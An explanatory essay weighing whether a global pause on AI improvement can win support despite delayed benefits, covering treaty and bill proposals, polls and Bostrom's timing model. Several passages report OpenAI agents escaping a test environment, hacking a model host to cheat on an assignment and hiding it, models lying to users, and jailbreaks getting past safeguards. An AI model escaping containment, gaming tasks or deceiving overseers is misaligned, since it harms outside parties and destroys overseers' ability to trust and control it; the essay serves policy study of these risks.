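# Can a global pause on AI improvements win political support if it delays promised benefits?

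## What a pause would stop and what winning support would require

A global pause on AI improvement, also called a total moratorium, is a proposed worldwide halt to work that makes general-purpose AI systems more capable. It would last until developers met stated conditions, usually by showing that stronger systems would be safe. Supporters fear that people could lose control of such systems or use them to kill on a very large scale. Opponents answer that a pause would also delay medical treatments, cheaper energy and better harvests. Supporters therefore have to persuade voters and governments either to accept the lives, health or income lost to the delay or to believe that these losses would be small. How hard this is depends on what would stop, and campaigners have used "pause" for anything from six months without one kind of training to a freeze that might last decades.

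### Platforms and applications

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that a developer trains on enormous amounts of text and other data until it can do many kinds of task. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Other companies use them as platforms for their own products, called applications. A medical software firm might use a model for a diagnostic assistant, and a farming service might use the same model to answer questions about crop disease.

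The diagnostic assistant can improve in two ways. The software firm can work on the application, by connecting it to patient records or testing it on local cases. Or the model's developer can release a stronger model, which improves the assistant, the crop service and every other product on the same platform. A global pause would stop this second kind of improvement, a platform-level improvement, while leaving the software firm free to keep working on its product.

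A platform-level improvement cannot be divided by use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how an automated training process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights, whose workings remain largely opaque to the people who run the process. The model has no separate medical section that developers could strengthen while leaving a weapons section alone.

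A new AI model might predict more reliably how a change to a molecule alters its effect on the body, and explain better why a laboratory procedure failed. A chemist looking for a drug needs both abilities, and so does someone who wants to make a weapon. Knowledge of what will harm a patient can also be used to harm people deliberately, and good troubleshooting advice can replace laboratory experience that most would-be attackers lack. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI captures the power of cognition and can therefore bring about great good and great ill, much as the human mind can.

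Developers have some control over who can use a capability. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or reserve the strongest version for vetted laboratories. Amodei argues that the danger of a biological weapon depends on these safeguards and on how well developers test them. He is right that safeguards matter, but they leave the capability in the model. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still get past them fairly easily with carefully worded requests, and a thief who copies the model can try to remove them. Legislators face the same problem. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban systems able to "uplift" the design of biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), while Casar looks forward to AI's "medical breakthroughs". Depending on how a regulator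 interpreted "uplift", the ban could cover the model that a drug company most wants.

### A ladder of restrictions

The table lists seven restrictions from mildest to strictest. The first five are narrower restrictions, which limit some models, methods or uses and let other capability gains continue. Several of them are forms of pacing, which slows frontier development without stopping it.

| Restriction | Benefits that continue | Benefits that it delays |
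|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | All of them | Almost none |
| Mandatory safety standards | Those of every model that passes | Those of models that fail or await a test |
| Waiting periods | Those of each new model, which customers can use at once | Those of later models, by weeks or months |
| Limits on computing power for AI research | Those of existing models, with more capacity to serve customers | Those of later models, by perhaps a year |
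| Ban on superintelligence alone | Those of all models below the legal line | Whatever only superintelligence could deliver |
| Halt to all platform-level improvements | Those of existing models, new applications and exempted narrow systems | Those that need a more capable general-purpose model |
| Shutdown of existing models | Those of specialised and older software | Those of general-purpose models, including services already in use |

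Reporting duties cover how companies use their computing power as well as what goes wrong. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and wants it slowed, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers. Outside auditors would check the figures (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

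The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes, as one option, a safety standard that caps risk, for example at less than a 1% chance per month that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe. If a regulator set the cap so low that no company could prove compliance, the standard would in effect be a halt.

Waiting periods and research limits both target recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Under a waiting period, a developer may sell a new, more capable model but may not yet use it to develop the next one. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The uncertainty is wide, and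 the less AI speeds up its own development, the shorter the delay would be.

Limits on computing power could help today's users. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a worked example in which a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to making models more capable from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the burst of very fast progress they expect from automated research. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes such a shift only if automated research crosses a risk threshold, with some of the resources going to new applications.

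A ban on superintelligence alone sounds much milder than a halt if the term means AI far beyond human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. In its press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a far lower bar, and a strict regulator might think today's frontier models are close to clearing it.

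Enforcement pulls the line lower still. Nobody can reliably predict at what point in training a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, conclude that governments must stop well short of it. Their plan for preventing superintelligence is therefore, in practice, a halt to all platform-level improvements. It would work roughly like this:

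- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring, and anything smaller is free.
- Inspectors monitor AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to sit in a monitored facility.
- Governments prohibit research into better training methods, because such methods would let developers get stronger models out of the same number of operations.
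- Existing models keep running, and carve-outs (written exemptions) protect specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan forgoes beneficial capabilities and might have to last for decades. Their possible conditions for ending it include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

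Few people have advocated shutting down existing models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts that during a 2023 debate on pausing AI, the policy researcher David Manheim was surprised to find a "non-trivial group" that wanted to go back to before GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A shutdown would take away services that people already use, whereas a halt would withhold only future ones.

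### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

The public campaign began on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general. They wanted laboratories to use the time to make existing systems safer and more accurate, and said society could enjoy a long "AI summer" of benefits from those systems.

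The six months passed without a pause. By then the proposal had so few defenders, even among people who thought AI might destroy the world, that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for it. Astral Codex Ten describes the letter as a compromise that people signed to express support for various stronger positions. Many also thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause would not have delayed them or achieved anything.

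The institute's next major demand had no end date. Its statement of 22 October 2025, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day, called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement does not specify who would judge either condition. The second condition is unusual because it would keep even a demonstrably safe system illegal for as long as the public did not want it.

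More than 134,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but they interpret it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and signatory, says in Hardin's press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

Events came faster in 2026:

- **25 March:** Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put forward a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026).
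- **4 June:** Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, the first frontier company to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its AI agents got out of a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies.
- **28 July:** More than 1,200 employees of AI companies ask the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, covers their statement, "Pacing the Frontier".
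- **12 September:** Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower capability gains, and the heads of other large AI companies add their voices, as Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports.
- **23 September:** Sanders and Casar unveil their bill.
- **30 November:** Amodei outlines a law for pacing the frontier, and in the same essay rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

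In early December 2026 no country has adopted a halt.

### Five tests of political success

Advocates who claim that a pause can win politically may mean that most people approve of it, that a legislature votes for it, that the head of government consents to it, that rival states agree to it, or that it lasts for several years. A pause could meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

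A majority of US adults may already support something close to a pause. In the poll that accompanied the October 2025 statement, 30% said that no one should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that developers should wait until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The question was about superhuman AI, however, not a halt to every improvement in general-purpose models.

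A legislator who votes for a pause may also face consequences that a poll respondent does not. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a halt could reduce constituents' savings. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* that the Sanders-Casar bill "faces long odds" in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

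The president also has a say in whether the US adopts a pause, because the president can veto a bill and the administration negotiates with other governments. Roll Call reported that Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in a speech to the United Nations in September 2026. His administration has preferred voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

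A US president who wanted a global pause could not deliver it alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimated that a deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. In 2025, they judged that neither government was worried enough to agree.

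Keeping a pause in place for several years is a technical problem as well as a political one. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. If the research ban failed and that trend continued, then after a little over four years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today with fewer than 10²², which is below the level at which their plan requires any monitoring. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until the rules covered ordinary computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the public probably would not stand for this once a ban began to interfere with people's laptops and gaming machines.

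A pause could also last too long. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett, who opposed most forms of pause, pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. A pause that became permanent would keep delaying benefits after the reason for it had gone, so voters have as much reason to ask how it would end as what it would stop.

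## The case that a full pause can win support

The case for a full pause rests on four claims. First, superintelligence could kill everyone. Second, nobody can tell in advance which improvement will make a model that dangerous, so developers have to stop improving all models. Third, existing models can keep running, so people would keep most of the benefits they expect over the next few years. Fourth, once voters and governments understand the danger, they will accept waiting for the remaining benefits. If the claims about danger are true, a pause may well be necessary, but whether it can win support depends more on what existing models can deliver and how much delay people will accept.

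### A danger with no visible edge

Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement of November 2025 sets out how a full pause would work, write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Amodei, who opposes a pause, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than this, for example in the nuclear industry.

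These numbers are guesses. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record to check them against, and most of the researchers in the survey gave a figure below 10%. But the argument holds even if the numbers are much too high, because even a 1% risk would be many times higher than risks that governments refuse to accept elsewhere.

The claim that nobody can tell in advance when AI will cross the line is better supported. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI abilities directly, and they count arithmetic operations only because nobody can predict those abilities before training.

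They also have a less obvious reason for stopping early. As long as no existing model is dangerous to run, governments only have to control training. Once a company has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments must also control who runs it and for what, which is far more intrusive. So an early halt would let the public keep using the models it has.

The argument that a pause would let people keep today's AI was stronger in 2025 than it is now. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the escape that the company disclosed in July 2026. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for answers to their assignment and tried to hide the cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A government frightened enough by this to halt all further progress might not be willing to leave the same agents running. Advocates want to say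 both that AI is close to catastrophic and that today's AI is safe enough to keep, and each new model makes it harder to defend both claims.

### What the draft agreement leaves running

Under the draft, companies could keep running every model they had trained before it took effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Developers had published many of them for anyone to download, so governments could not have recalled those anyway.

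Companies could not improve these models much, however. Scher and colleagues would cap further training of an older model at 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for a new one. Most of the work of building an application would fit under this cap. A firm could adapt a model to a hospital's records without asking anyone if the training took fewer than 10²² operations, about a week on 16 H100 chips. It could also write better instructions for the model, because the research ban does not cover methods that leave a model's weights unchanged.

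A company that wanted to train a new medium-sized model, using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would face much stricter requirements. It would have to hand over its code, give international staff supervised access to all its training data and use only methods from an approved list. Then it would have to wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues include protections for health records and trade secrets, but a drug company might still object to these terms.

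The draft has looser rules for specialised AI. The director-general of the agreement's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other activities that the director-general considers safe. An exempted project could even exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision. This is a real concession to the objection that a pause would lose benefits, but it has two limits. First, the United States and China could each veto an exemption, so an American laboratory with a promising cancer model might need China's consent to train it. Second, exemptions suit models that do one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. They don't suit a model that can read the literature, plan experiments and work out why one failed, because that is a general-purpose model, and the agreement is meant to stop improvements to those.

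The obvious question is whether something cheaper would do. Scher and colleagues go through several candidates:

- **Limit chips but not research.** Better methods would undo the limits, and some of them come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, worth roughly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips at all.
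- **Pause for five years.** They accept that this might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short to solve the problem.
- **Have AI do the safety research.** An early system may be too weak to work out how to control a superintelligence, and a system strong enough to do it may be too dangerous to trust.
- **Build defences.** Some attacks are much cheaper than the defence against them, and biological weapons may be one example.
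- **License developers.** Regulators do not know how to make a superintelligence safe any more than companies do.

These are good reasons to doubt that a less demanding plan would be enough, but weaker reasons to prefer the full plan, because a less demanding one might remove much of the danger and have a much better chance of adoption. The full plan also has drawbacks besides delayed benefits. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead, losses for industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of abuse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. They too would start small, and their appendix sets out stages that begin with transparency and build up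 to the full agreement as political will grows.

### Growth on today's models

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, asks for a much shorter pause. According to Semafor, its *AI 2040: Plan A* has the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years so that the industry can put safety measures in place, while growth continues to unprecedented levels. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people will enjoy the abundance only if they avoid the risks.

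The growth comes from using existing abilities more widely. Semafor's reviewer thinks current models could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped today, as long as there were enough data centres and other infrastructure to run them. A pause would free some of this capacity, because companies could shift computing power from development to customers, as in Larsen and Dean's example. In medicine, this would mean more hospitals and laboratories using models like today's on more problems at once. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* set out his other AI proposal, a moratorium that would prevent this growth by stopping the data centres too.

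Semafor's reviewer liked the economics of Plan A better than its politics. The reviewer thought the story read "a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders set aside greed and self-interest, and called the methods for catching cheats "pretty far-out". The reviewer also wondered whether a message about prosperity would win more support than one based on fear, which the AI safety movement has mostly relied on. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis and that others might turn it into something more persuasive.

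Plan A and the draft agreement both depend on the claim that existing models preserve most of the benefits, but the claim is much more plausible for Plan A. The loss from a pause is the gap between the models people have and the models they would have had, which starts at zero and widens every year. After two years, hospitals and farms might still be learning to use the models that were available when the pause began. After twenty or thirty years, the gap could include most of what AI's backers have promised. An advocate who says that people will keep "most near-term benefits" is probably right about a two-year pause, but that assurance is little comfort if the pause lasts for decades, because by then the missing benefits are no longer near-term.

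Support for a pause also depends on which benefits people have in mind. Existing models already provide most of what people want from a translation or a second opinion on a scan, but none has delivered the cure for dementia that some people hope for. How far such a cure depends on stronger general-purpose models is a factual question, and advocates of a pause mostly assume an answer without arguing for it.

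Existing models can become more useful without any new training, through better tools, better instructions or more computing time for each question. The more of these improvements a pause permits, the less it delays benefits, but some of the added capabilities might be dangerous. Advocates rarely discuss this difficulty. Scher and colleagues already worry about models that get better results by using more computing power when they answer, because limits on training do not restrict this. If governments tightened the rules in response, the restrictions would begin to affect the uses that advocates had promised to protect.

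### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill text bans anyone from building or deploying AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, or that could plan and bring about humanity's downfall. The summary that Sanders and Casar had released three weeks earlier also covered systems that merely match people or could easily be modified to do so. The newer wording is therefore less likely to cover existing models, though that may change soon.

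The bill's pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. This threshold is ten times the limit in the draft agreement, and DeepSeek-R1 would fall below it. At the recent pace of improvement in training methods, a tenfold difference equals about two years of progress. The bill would therefore be easier than the draft agreement to get around with more efficient training.

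The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, Stan reports. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call. The department would monitor frontier models and oversee both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

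Scher and colleagues would end their halt when researchers had shown that they could solve the safety problem, whereas the bill ends its pause when officials have set up an office and written its rules. A president who disliked the pause could end it within months by appointing sympathetic officials to issue weak rules, and one who wanted it to continue could leave posts empty, so voters would not know in advance how much delay they were accepting.

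Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Their summary lists no exemptions for medicine, science or any other use. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI depends instead on the threshold, which leaves smaller systems outside the pause whatever their use. A hospital could keep using a small model to read scans, but a company that wanted to train a very large one for drug discovery would have to wait.

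It is less clear what would happen to existing frontier models. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, who worked from the bill's section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference is crucial because current models already lie to their users despite developers' efforts, according to Scher and colleagues, and the OpenAI agents hid what they were doing. Today's models could stay in use if deception is only a ground for monitoring, but if it is a ground for prohibition, many of them may be illegal and the promise to preserve existing benefits fails. Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) takes the second view and argues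 that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Even on the milder reading, a company would eventually need a charter to keep selling a model above the threshold.

The bill's backers include people who build AI systems. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games". The Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Some campaigners, however, have not backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary.

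The bill has very little chance of passing in the present Congress. Republicans control both chambers, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it, and Axios took the proposal as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy. Rising concern has also given other ambitious Democrats a reason to act, but they seem to see an audience for milder measures. Fortune reports that in the same weeks, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both are possible presidential candidates in 2028.

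### Whether understanding brings consent

Scher and colleagues believe that political will would follow if people, including world leaders, understood how extreme the risks are. They also expect support from people who do not fear an AI takeover, because a halt would also reduce the risk of mass unemployment, war and misuse. Such a coalition is possible, since Sanders and Bannon agree on this issue despite agreeing on very little else.

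But some people understand the danger and still do not want a pause. The clearest case is Amodei, who has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 25%. Other leaders may take the same facts as a reason to race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September 2026, as Roll Call reported. Warnings that superintelligence would be immensely powerful give a president who believes them more reason to fear it, but also more reason to get it first.

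Fear of a rival would matter less if everyone stopped together. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that governments could agree on this because none of them gains from losing control of its own military systems. He wrote as officials gathered for an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and called on the United Kingdom to lead the effort. The article's precedents seem encouraging at first. The superpowers agreed to nuclear reductions during the Cold War, and 98% of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain helped to negotiate that convention and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it set standards for in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s, before most countries had faced the question.

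None of these precedents required people to give up much that they wanted. The Chemical Weapons Convention left the civilian chemical industry in business, and Britain regulated fertility treatment instead of stopping it. Hunt says the same is possible here, with targeted rules for the most powerful models and freedom for beneficial applications. But this doesn't address the benefits that need a more powerful model, which are the hard part of the trade-off. Britain also cannot bring about a pause without the United States and China, though it could host the negotiations. Hunt has one piece of evidence that industry might go along. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

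### Answering the patient

Most US adults tell pollsters that they would rather wait for superhuman AI, but agreeing to wait is easy when nobody has mentioned a sick relative whom the delay could harm. Two writers have addressed the harder question of whether people would support a pause even then.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2026 that she accepts a personal cancer risk in return for slower AI. Her view matters because opponents of a pause often speak on behalf of patients, and she might become one. However, she can consent only for herself. A person at risk of cancer may never develop it, or may develop it after the delay is over, and would die in an AI catastrophe like everyone else. For a person with a year to live, almost any delay removes the hope of a cure, while most of the protection goes to other people. Pierson's choice could be reasonable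 for her and for millions of healthy voters even if this patient would choose differently.

In *Removing the pressure to rush*, David Wood (2026) says he often hears people who want superintelligence quickly argue that it might kill us, but that ageing certainly will without it. About 100,000 people die of ageing each day, and on this view every day of delay adds to the total. Wood hypothesises that despair about ageing makes people tolerate more risk from AI, and that visible progress against ageing would make them more patient.

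A rough calculation shows how much delay this argument can justify. Suppose that superintelligence would end all deaths from ageing on the day it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean about 37 million more deaths. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, equal to about 22 years of those deaths. Removing the whole danger would therefore justify up to 22 years of delay, even with this very generous assumption about superintelligence and no weight given to future generations. Removing only a tenth of the danger would justify about two years. By this measure, Plan A could be justified even if it had only modest success, but a pause of several decades might not be, unless future people count or the cures would have come slowly anyway.

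Wood wants to find some of the cures without superintelligence, so that a pause would delay fewer of them. Wood proposes funding experiments at the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, and has an interest in the outcome as its part-time executive director. Researchers would give middle-aged mice several treatments at once, each repairing a different kind of damage in cells and tissues, with the aim of at least doubling the mice's remaining lifespan. For 50-year-old people who would normally live to about 80, doubling would mean living to 110 on average. A first project combined four treatments and found that their effects added up, but fell short of this goal. The second uses eight and is in a pilot phase. Wood thinks today's AI could analyse the results, because missing data holds the field back more than a lack of intelligence does.

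Unlike most answers to the objection, this one offers people a benefit. In an earlier post, from November 2025, Wood warned that people are likely to rebel if the only message they hear is "pause" or "sacrifice". He compares safer forms of AI, built without goals or a will of their own, to clean energy, which people adopt readily once it becomes cheaper than dirty energy. He hopes that safer AI could be a similarly attractive alternative, but admits that it is hard to say where safe AI ends and dangerous AI begins.

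Wood's argument is weak in linking results in mice to political support for a pause. Wood offers no survey or experiment to show that good news about ageing would make anyone more cautious about AI, and it could make people less cautious if they credited AI with the success. The news is most likely to persuade technologists who want superintelligence because they hope to escape death, a small but influential group. The advances would also come too late to win support for a pause in the next year or two, though soon enough to make a long one easier to keep. Wood expects the decisive mouse result by the end of 2030, probably from a third project, and treatments that take five years off a person's biological age by 2035.

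## The case that lost benefits rule a pause out

Opponents of a pause make two claims, often together, about the benefits it would delay. The moral claim is that delay kills people, so a pause would be wrong even if every voter wanted it. The political claim is that people will not give up cures and growth, so no government could win support for a pause even if it were right. Either claim could be true without the other, because voters sometimes support policies that cause deaths and reject policies that would save lives.

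The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the moral claim bluntly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, writing that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths and calling deaths that unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The claim also works as a political slogan, since few politicians want to argue for more deaths. But it leaves out the possibility that AI itself kills people. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that delaying superintelligence would lead to deaths if superintelligence did not kill "exactly the same people".

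Anyone who uses the moral claim against a pause therefore has to compare the deaths from waiting with the deaths from a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this comparison in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His conclusions carry extra weight because he did as much as anyone to get people to take the danger of superintelligence seriously.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

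About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it and may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

Bostrom looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the most years of life on average. His simplest model makes these assumptions:

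- Before launch, the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom turns this into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year.
- After a successful launch, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to about 1 in 1,400, which is what healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries face now. Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years.
- After a failed launch, everyone dies at once.
- For as long as people wait, safety research cuts the chance of failure by a fixed percentage each year.

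Suppose people had to launch today or never, and launching carried a chance x of extinction. Launching would give them an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching would give them 40. Launching would be better for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misuse. It shows that a terrible gamble can be better than certain death if waiting for better odds is impossible. Most advocates of a pause want to wait. Even Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon, would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own.

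When people can wait, each extra year costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, and in return it makes the launch safer. It is worth waiting until the chance of failure has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research shrinks the danger. If research cuts the danger by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. At that point another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, and another year of ordinary deaths would cancel the gain.

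The table shows how long people should wait in this model, using figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk from research | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

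A long wait makes sense when the danger is high and safety research reduces it steadily but not quickly. If research is very slow, launching at once is usually better because waiting reduces the danger so little. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough to complete it.

Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences, which change these figures but not the overall pattern. The eight-month wait in the table grows to 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the wait disappears. If they also value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth, the wait returns, at 1.1 years. In this last version, people who start with a 50% risk wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. This follows from maximising expected years of life, but it is hard to imagine a government defending it.

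### The pause that Bostrom would accept

Bostrom does not reject every pause. The best time for one, in his view, is just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He expects safety research to speed up sharply then, because researchers can test the real system and use it as an assistant. In his illustrative figures, the danger falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5 or 10% a year for the following five years, and hardly falls after that.

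Suppose that AGI is five years away and that research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives would then last less than four months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, those facing a 20% risk today should rush to build it and then pause, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch it 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

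A global pause on all platform-level improvements would do the reverse, since it would stop developers well before AGI. Opponents can therefore cite Bostrom against an immediate global pause, though not against pausing in general. But his advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes and does not measure. That burst might not come if the system can deceive its testers, as the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 tried to do. Bostrom's figures also leave out the difficulty of controlling who runs a dangerous model once it exists, which is Scher and colleagues' reason for stopping early.

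Bostrom's view of a pause also depends on who imposes it. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to spend its lead on extra safety work, because that pause ends on its own when a rival catches up, but he thinks current leads are a few months at most. A government moratorium could last too long, or could push the work into military programmes if it exempted national security. A tightly enforced international ban worries him more in one respect, because development could not continue anywhere and the world might give up advanced AI for good. He is more open to a deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest centres are idle.

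### Deaths, preferences and people not yet born

The death rate in Bostrom's model makes waiting look much worse than it would be. A 1-in-40 chance of dying would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, when the true number is about 62 million. Bostrom picked the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die near the end of that span. A healthy 30-year-old has very little chance of dying during a five-year pause.

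With the actual death rate of about 0.76% a year in Bostrom's formula, and research that cuts the danger by 10% a year, people should keep waiting until the risk falls to 6% instead of 19%. Someone who starts at 20% should then wait about 11 years, not eight months. The true wait is a little shorter, because people alive today would die at a rising rate as they aged. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should still launch immediately. But for anyone who accepts a risk in the range Amodei has given, 10 to 25%, Bostrom's own method now supports a longer pause than the couple of years in Plan A, as long as safety research makes steady progress.

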